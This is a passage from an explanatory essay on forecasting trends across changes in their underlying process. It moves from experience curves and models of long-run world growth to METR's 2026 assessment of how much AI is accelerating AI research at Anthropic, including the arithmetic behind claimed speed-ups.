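where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and τ is the number of years ahead. F is the total growth in log production over those years, and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past data. In the example, the expression in brackets is 2.4 if production keeps its old pace and 8.4 if it doubles every year. The standard deviation nearly doubles, because any mistake in ω now applies to four times as much growth. Even this assumes that the forecaster knows future production in advance, as Lafond and colleagues did in their tests.

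A more basic problem is that low costs can cause high production. If a product gets cheaper for a reason unrelated to production and people buy more of it, the data will show costs falling as production rises, even if factories learned nothing from making more. A government that ordered extra units to bring the cost down would then not get the drop it expected, which is the kind of failure Lucas warned about.

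Data from the Second World War can avoid this problem, because the American government ordered weapons according to military need more than price. Lafond and Farmer later studied this period with the economic historian Diana Greenwald and attributed the fall in the cost of military products about equally to growing experience and to a trend that depended only on time. If the same split applied to the example above, two years of rapid production would reduce the cost by 24%.

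| What drives the cost | Fall in cost over the two years |
| --- | --- |
| Time alone | 11% |
| Time and experience equally | 24% |
| Experience alone | 36% |

The wartime result suggests that extra production does lower costs, but by less than experience curves predict. Lafond and colleagues also cite studies in which technologies improved considerably with little new production experience. In some fields, costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by the number of patents, did not grow exponentially.

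### More money or a better method

Plotting progress against production or spending, instead of time, helps show whether a jump came from a better method or just from more production or spending. If a laboratory suddenly spends ten times as much and gets the results its past experience would predict for that amount, the jump disappears on the new chart. A better method still shows up as a jump, because each dollar achieves more than before.

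Jumps that come from more spending lead to different forecasts than jumps that come from a better method. Repeating a jump that came from a tenfold increase in spending takes another tenfold increase, which can't go on for long. A budget that started at $10 million and grew tenfold every three years would exceed $74 trillion, roughly world economic output in 2019, after about 21 years. A better method may keep producing gains on a constant budget until it reaches its limits, as the copper-oxide superconductors seemed to do for a while.

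The choice of metric can rule out the possibility that a jump came only from buying more of an existing technology. The first nuclear weapons came from an enormously expensive project, but their jump in explosive power per kilogram required a new method, since a large pile of TNT is no more powerful per kilogram than a small one. A jump in the tonnage of the largest ship is more ambiguous, because an owner can get a larger ship partly by paying for more iron.

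Most cases involve both more spending and new methods. Christiano attributed much of AlphaZero's lead over earlier Go programs to a large laboratory taking up the problem, but the laboratory spent part of its money on developing new methods. Research spending may also take years to produce results, so anyone who compares this year's progress with this year's spending can credit a new method with gains that came from much earlier spending.

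Rising spending can also keep a trend steady while the process behind it changes. Computer chips improved at a fairly regular pace for decades, but Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that maintaining this pace has become increasingly expensive. Such a trend has a z-score near zero every year, but it will slow if spending merely stops growing.

### Changes of process as the reference class

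If processes change from time to time, a forecaster can treat the past changes as a reference class and ask how large the next one might be. The economist Robin Hanson does this for the world economy in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He combined estimates of population and production into a record of world output over two million years, and found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, fitted its 54 data points well. His preferred model lets each transition between modes be abrupt or gradual. He added the growth of animal brains since about 550 million BC as an earlier mode for comparison.

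| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 | more than 9.2 |

Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This would explain why output grew by broadly similar factors in each mode before the next one took over. If another mode arrives and is faster by one of the three factors in the table, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, an estimate Hanson calls "remarkably precise".

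The precision comes from three factors that happen to be close together, one of which is based on brain size. If the logarithms of these factors are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time, after allowing for the tiny sample, runs from about 3 days to 8 weeks. Hanson concedes that brain size doesn't translate very directly into economic output. Without it, only two transitions remain, and the interval runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years.

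The number of modes is uncertain too. A model that added four exponential modes fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Its possible doubling times for the next mode ranged from 0.05 to 4 years. The forecast also changed as Hanson revised his work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) said the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

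The timing of the next mode is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. If it lasted for as many doublings as the brain mode, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. But the industrial mode had already begun by 1900, and predicting it from the earlier modes is a harder test. Someone in the farming era who applied the two earlier speedup factors, 152 and 246, would have forecast a doubling time of about four to six years. That is close to the 6.3 years that industry eventually reaches in Hanson's model, but when he wrote, the economy was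 actually doubling about every 15 years.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposed checking whether growth was steady within the older modes, but acknowledged that the data on those periods are poor. The list of past changes in growth also depends on what is measured. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. He also found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) again found that constant amounts fit better. On their account, a falling percentage growth rate does not show that the process has changed. If productivity rises by 2 units a year, growth is 2% when the level is 100 and 1% when it is 200.

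### A process that speeds up without changing

A growth rate can rise even though the process stays the same. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman imagines an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold, to 4. The next generation follows the same rules but has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

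Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a one-variable version of this idea to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Apart from a small adjustment for depreciation and random shocks, the model is

growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. For any B above zero, the equation eventually sends output to infinity, after a number of years equal to 1 / (B × current growth rate). With shocks included, Roodman's median date for this is 2047.

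He treats the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that would eventually matter, such as limited natural resources, rather than as a literal forecast. But he also warns against dismissing the model on the grounds that the modern economy has nothing to do with the past. Forecasters who claim the process has changed whenever they dislike what an old trend implies can explain away any evidence.

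The model's main advantage is that it specifies how large its errors should be, so Roodman could test whether the Industrial Revolution belonged to the same process as earlier history. For each date from 1600 on, he fitted the model only to earlier observations, simulated thousands of possible paths to that date, and found the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the process had never changed, the 14 percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

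World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the model's simulated paths. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then taken the earlier growth into account. Under the model, the chance that three particular observations would all be above the 90th percentile is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of finding any three in a row among the 14 is about 1 in 90. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 were all low.

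One result at the 95th percentile would be weak evidence of a change, but three together are much stronger. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. A separate check found correlated errors in the model fitted to the whole record. If the model were right, a correlation that strong would occur less than one time in 100.

The equation's predictions show the same pattern in more familiar units. The predictions in the table come from applying Roodman's final estimates to output at the start of each period, without the random shocks.

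| Period | Predicted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1700–1820 | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.61% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.78% | 2.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

The predicted date of the explosion depends on the fitted equation's overestimate of recent growth. The equation has output growing at about 7% a year in 2019, which would lead to infinite output in about 25 years. Actual growth that year was 2.9%, and putting that rate into the same formula moves the date to about 2080. Hanson's preferred model also overestimates recent growth, implying a rate of more than 5% a year by 2020.

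An earlier forecast of this kind went wrong within a decade. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The demographic transition, in which people had fewer children as they became richer, helps explain why population and output stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more people, who produced more ideas and still more output. In rich countries, the link from output to population weakened in the late nineteenth century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can reconcile 10,000 years of accelerating world output with 150 years of steady growth per person in the leading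 economies. If so, the acceleration model described a real process, which changed when this link weakened. A forecaster who expects acceleration to return should be able to say what will replace the link.

Commenters on Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity* debated whether growth speeds up smoothly or in episodes. Garfinkel thought ten thousand years of history were too varied for a single-variable model with a few stable parameters. Roodman agreed that episodes might describe the record better, but objected that people often compare such models without specifying how large or how closely related the errors should be. Without that, any curve fits, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error.

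Roodman also pointed out that explosive growth is still possible if growth comes in episodes. If the next two modes were each faster by one of the factors in Hanson's table, output would double roughly every one to three hours in the second. However, Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### How long will an unexplained trend last?

When a forecaster can't identify the process behind a trend, Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes using Lindy's law to estimate how soon the trend is likely to change. The law gives a trend that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting s more. In Alexander's example, a sign lists one geyser's last eruption as 100,000 years ago and another's as 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think the second is far more likely to erupt in the next hour.

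The rule follows from assuming that the visitor arrives at a random moment. If a trend lasts T years in total and the visitor sees it after t years, t/T is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if t/T is no more than t/(t + s), and the probability of this is t/(t + s). When s equals t, the probability is one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again. The average forecast is infinite, not equal to the trend's age as the essay states, because the rule gives too much probability to extremely long lives.

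People rarely look at trends at random moments, and often start paying attention when a trend has just become dramatic or when they have reason to think it is ending. The essay applies the rule to AI by assuming a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, but says it is unclear what this means for AI. In a more general version, the probability that a trend that has lasted t years will last another s years is (t/(t + s))<sup>k</sup>, and the usual rule sets k at 1. The essay's 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years becomes 12% if k is 0.5 and 40% if k is 2. A forecaster could estimate k from the lifetimes of many comparable trends, but that would again require a reference class.

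The rule also gives conflicting answers if the forecaster can describe the trend in more than one way. According to Roodman's paper, output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. In 2020 that trend was 200 years old, so it had a 200/280, or 71%, chance of lasting until 2100. But the acceleration of the world economy was about 12,000 years old, so it had a 99% chance of lasting that long. These forecasts are hard to reconcile. With population growth slowing, output per person in the leading countries would almost certainly have to grow faster for world output to keep accelerating.

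Lindy's law is therefore most useful against someone who claims, without giving a reason, that a long trend is about to end. The essay recommends a forecast based on the underlying process where one is available. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it does not need to know how long the epidemic has lasted. If a forecaster knows that a trend depends on a budget doubling every year, the remaining funds are better evidence than the trend's age.

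## Has AI changed the process behind AI progress?

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. If that help is large enough, the process behind the old trend has changed, and past growth rates are a poor guide to future ones. But a steeper trend alone can't show this, because several other changes would steepen it just as much.

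Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives five possible explanations for the high scores of Claude Mythos Preview. The scores might be a fluke, Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. The model might also have learned general skills for working independently, or AI might already be speeding up research. These explanations lead to different forecasts. Todd pointed out that a company can't keep increasing its training compute so fast, so a jump from extra compute only brings future progress forward, while help from AI could grow with every new model.

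### What Anthropic argued in April 2026

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold where AI roughly doubles the pace of the company's progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold, even though its capability index had started rising faster.

Anthropic's most direct evidence for crediting human researchers with the gains came from interviews with the people who built the model. Outsiders couldn't check this because the company withheld most of the details. People may also forget AI help that came in small pieces, such as a bug fixed an hour sooner.

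Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company took this figure seriously but argued that research doesn't speed up in proportion, because it also needs computing power and good ideas. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research doubted the figure itself. Taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour. Redwood Research thought a gain that large very unlikely.

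Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than they first seemed. The model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This is evidence that AI couldn't yet do the research alone, but it could still have been speeding up the people who did.

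In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR thought the report missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It also thought an internal staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

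### METR's assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined much of Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use and past efficiency gains, and held about 15 interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

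In April, Anthropic had calculated a ratio of 1.86 with only two models after the break. METR's result is almost the same but covers many more months, so it is much less likely to be a fluke caused by one model. The ratio still depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

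Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about parts of it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work.

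### What the unreleased models add

A public chart leaves out models that a company is still testing or has decided to keep for itself. METR's data included several such models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

These models raised the estimate only modestly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own figure was higher because it included new unreleased models. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but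 argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

A smaller change of slope is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart on LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. A forecaster using that description would expect slower future progress than one using METR's figure of 1.9, because part of the past year's gain would then have come from a jump that may not happen again.

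Adding unreleased models can also exaggerate an acceleration if the analyst dates them differently. Suppose the analyst plots older models by release date but the newest by the date it finished training, two months before its release. A year's progress then appears to have taken ten months, which raises the measured growth rate by 20% even if the actual rate hasn't changed. A fair comparison uses the same kind of date for every model.

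### Ruling out computing power

Anthropic was already using more training compute every year before October 2025, so compute could explain a bend in the trend only if its growth sped up a lot.

For example, suppose that the index had been rising by 15 points a year, half because training compute quadrupled annually and half because methods improved. For the index to rise by 29 points a year while methods still contributed 7.5, compute would have to contribute 21.5. If each quadrupling adds 7.5 points, compute would have to quadruple about 2.9 times a year, which is more than fiftyfold growth. METR could hardly have missed such a change, since it had compute figures for many kinds of training. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

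This counts against Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had simply trained a bigger model, at least as an explanation for the whole year. Other causes unrelated to AI assistance remain possible, including better ideas from human researchers, new data, and more computing power for experiments. A company could also speed up its models' progress by moving computing power from safety research to capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

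### What it means for AI to cause 80% of the speed-up

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

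The 80% is a share of the extra speed. If Anthropic's pace is 2.0 times the old one, the extra is 1.0 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.0 / 1.2).

| Pace compared with the old rate | Pace without AI, if AI causes 80% of the extra | Speed-up from AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
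| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If METR's central estimates are right, progress is twice as fast as before, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. This distinction partly explains why people can look at similar evidence and disagree about whether AI has doubled Anthropic's progress.

In August, Anthropic published a report that made the second comparison. In Benzinga's (2026) summary, the report found that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The unpublished version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic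 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic's current policy uses a third comparison. According to Cotra, the company will consider its threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

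The word "fastest" could matter because METR's 1.9 is the ratio of the past year's rate to the average rate before October 2025. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 20% above that average, the past year's rate would be only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra divides progress into two parts, more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. Her reasoning fits a simple formula:

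overall speed-up = (1 − f) + f × r

Here f is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and r is how much faster the methods now improve. Doubling overall progress requires r to be 3 if f is one half, or 2.5 if f is two thirds. Cotra considers a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and multiply together, so r is the square root of the gain in labour when computing power stays the same. An r of 2 to 3 then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. She guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast.

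The same formula supports part of Anthropic's argument in April. A true fourfold gain in labour gives an r of 2, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. Anthropic could therefore accept its staff's estimate and still deny that progress had doubled.

By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model were reporting about a 12-fold gain in informal Slack polls. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not company-wide gains. In a separate METR survey (2026), participants reported a median 3-fold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value because a researcher may finish four analyses in the time one used to take, even if only the first was worth doing.

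The amount of code engineers produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implied that researchers' output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, a doubling is far short of a tenfold gain, and by Cotra's formula it would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. But he estimated only the effect of coding agents, in an earlier quarter, and AI may also help researchers in other ways.

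### Was the old rate unusually slow?

Growth can also appear to speed up because the earlier period was unusually slow, and METR acknowledges that this may be true of Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025. On METR's chart, the AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which at a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20, the ratio would be about 1.45.

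Catching up is one way this could happen. A company behind its rivals can learn from their products and published research, and for a while it will improve faster than they do. On Epoch's public index, Anthropic's best released model went from about 2 points below the industry's trend line in February to half a point above it in June. The industry was gaining 14 points a year. If Anthropic made up those 2.5 points over a full year, it would gain 16.5 points, 1.2 times the industry's rate. Catching up on that scale could account for some of METR's 1.9, but not most of it.

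AI may also have contributed to the old rate. In METR's survey, participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 as early as March 2025, well before METR's baseline period ends. If Anthropic's researchers had similar help, comparing the past year with the baseline period understates AI's total contribution.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI mostly measures those. Choosing which research question to pursue is much harder to score or train for, so the index can rise quickly even if models improve more slowly at the parts of research that matter most. METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high.

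This also weakens the inference, because the argument that AI speeds up AI research depends on models being useful for research, not just scoring well. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. Anthropic's staff said the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance.

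The bias could also run the other way. METR found evidence that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. Many benchmarks have also become too easy for the best models, which makes further improvement hard to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in METR's tests of public models, whose skills relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

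### Steady growth across the industry

Epoch's index of the best public models makes it look less likely that AI doubled the pace of research at all the leading companies in October 2025. Such a doubling should have started to steepen the index's trend by the following summer, but the index rose steadily from its bend in 2024 up to September 2026.

But one company can speed up without changing the line much, particularly if it starts behind. Between February and June, the public line rose by nearly 5 points, and Anthropic's best released model closed 2.5 points of its gap to that line. Anthropic therefore gained a little over 7 points in four months, or about 21 points a year, one and a half times the industry's rate. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the gain is consistent with either no acceleration or a doubling.

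There is also a delay between a research advance and a public release. A forecaster who trusts METR's estimate can use it to predict scores on the public index. A company level with the line in June that kept improving at twice the line's pace would be about 7 points above it by December. If Anthropic releases its best model and the score is still close to the line, either Anthropic's progress has slowed or the AECI has been measuring something that Epoch's benchmarks don't.

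### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without causing progress to keep accelerating. A new tool might give every researcher a one-time speedup, after which progress continues at the higher rate or slows as good ideas run out. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each improvement has to speed researchers up by more than the added difficulty of the next one slows them down.

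In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Cotra's assumptions are enough to show what the answer depends on. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of a company's methods makes its researchers work twice as fast, while its computing power for experiments stays the same. Research then speeds up by √2, or 1.41. If the next doubling takes d times as much research as the last, the time it takes changes by a factor of

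d / 1.41

If d is 1.3, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If d is 1.6, each takes 13% longer, and progress slows unless the company adds more computing power or people. A fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether the acceleration sustains itself or fades. Anthropic's redactions included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders judge which case is closer to the truth.

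The result also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. In Cotra's model, researchers who work ten times as fast find better methods about 3.2 times as fast with the same computing power. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute, and combine as a harmonic average, the gain is only 1.8 times. Under that assumption, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the rate of finding better methods, because they would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Faster researchers alone could then never double the rate of overall progress while training compute grew at its old rate. METR's attribution, if correct, is therefore evidence that experiments limit research less than the harmonic average implies.

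Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up more and more as it improves, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster growth fits both that future and one in which the rate has risen once and will stay there. The self-reported gains seem to have grown, since staff reported a gain of 12 times in October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

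Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR on the day it published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that explaining the causes would help other companies go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its threshold.

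METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.
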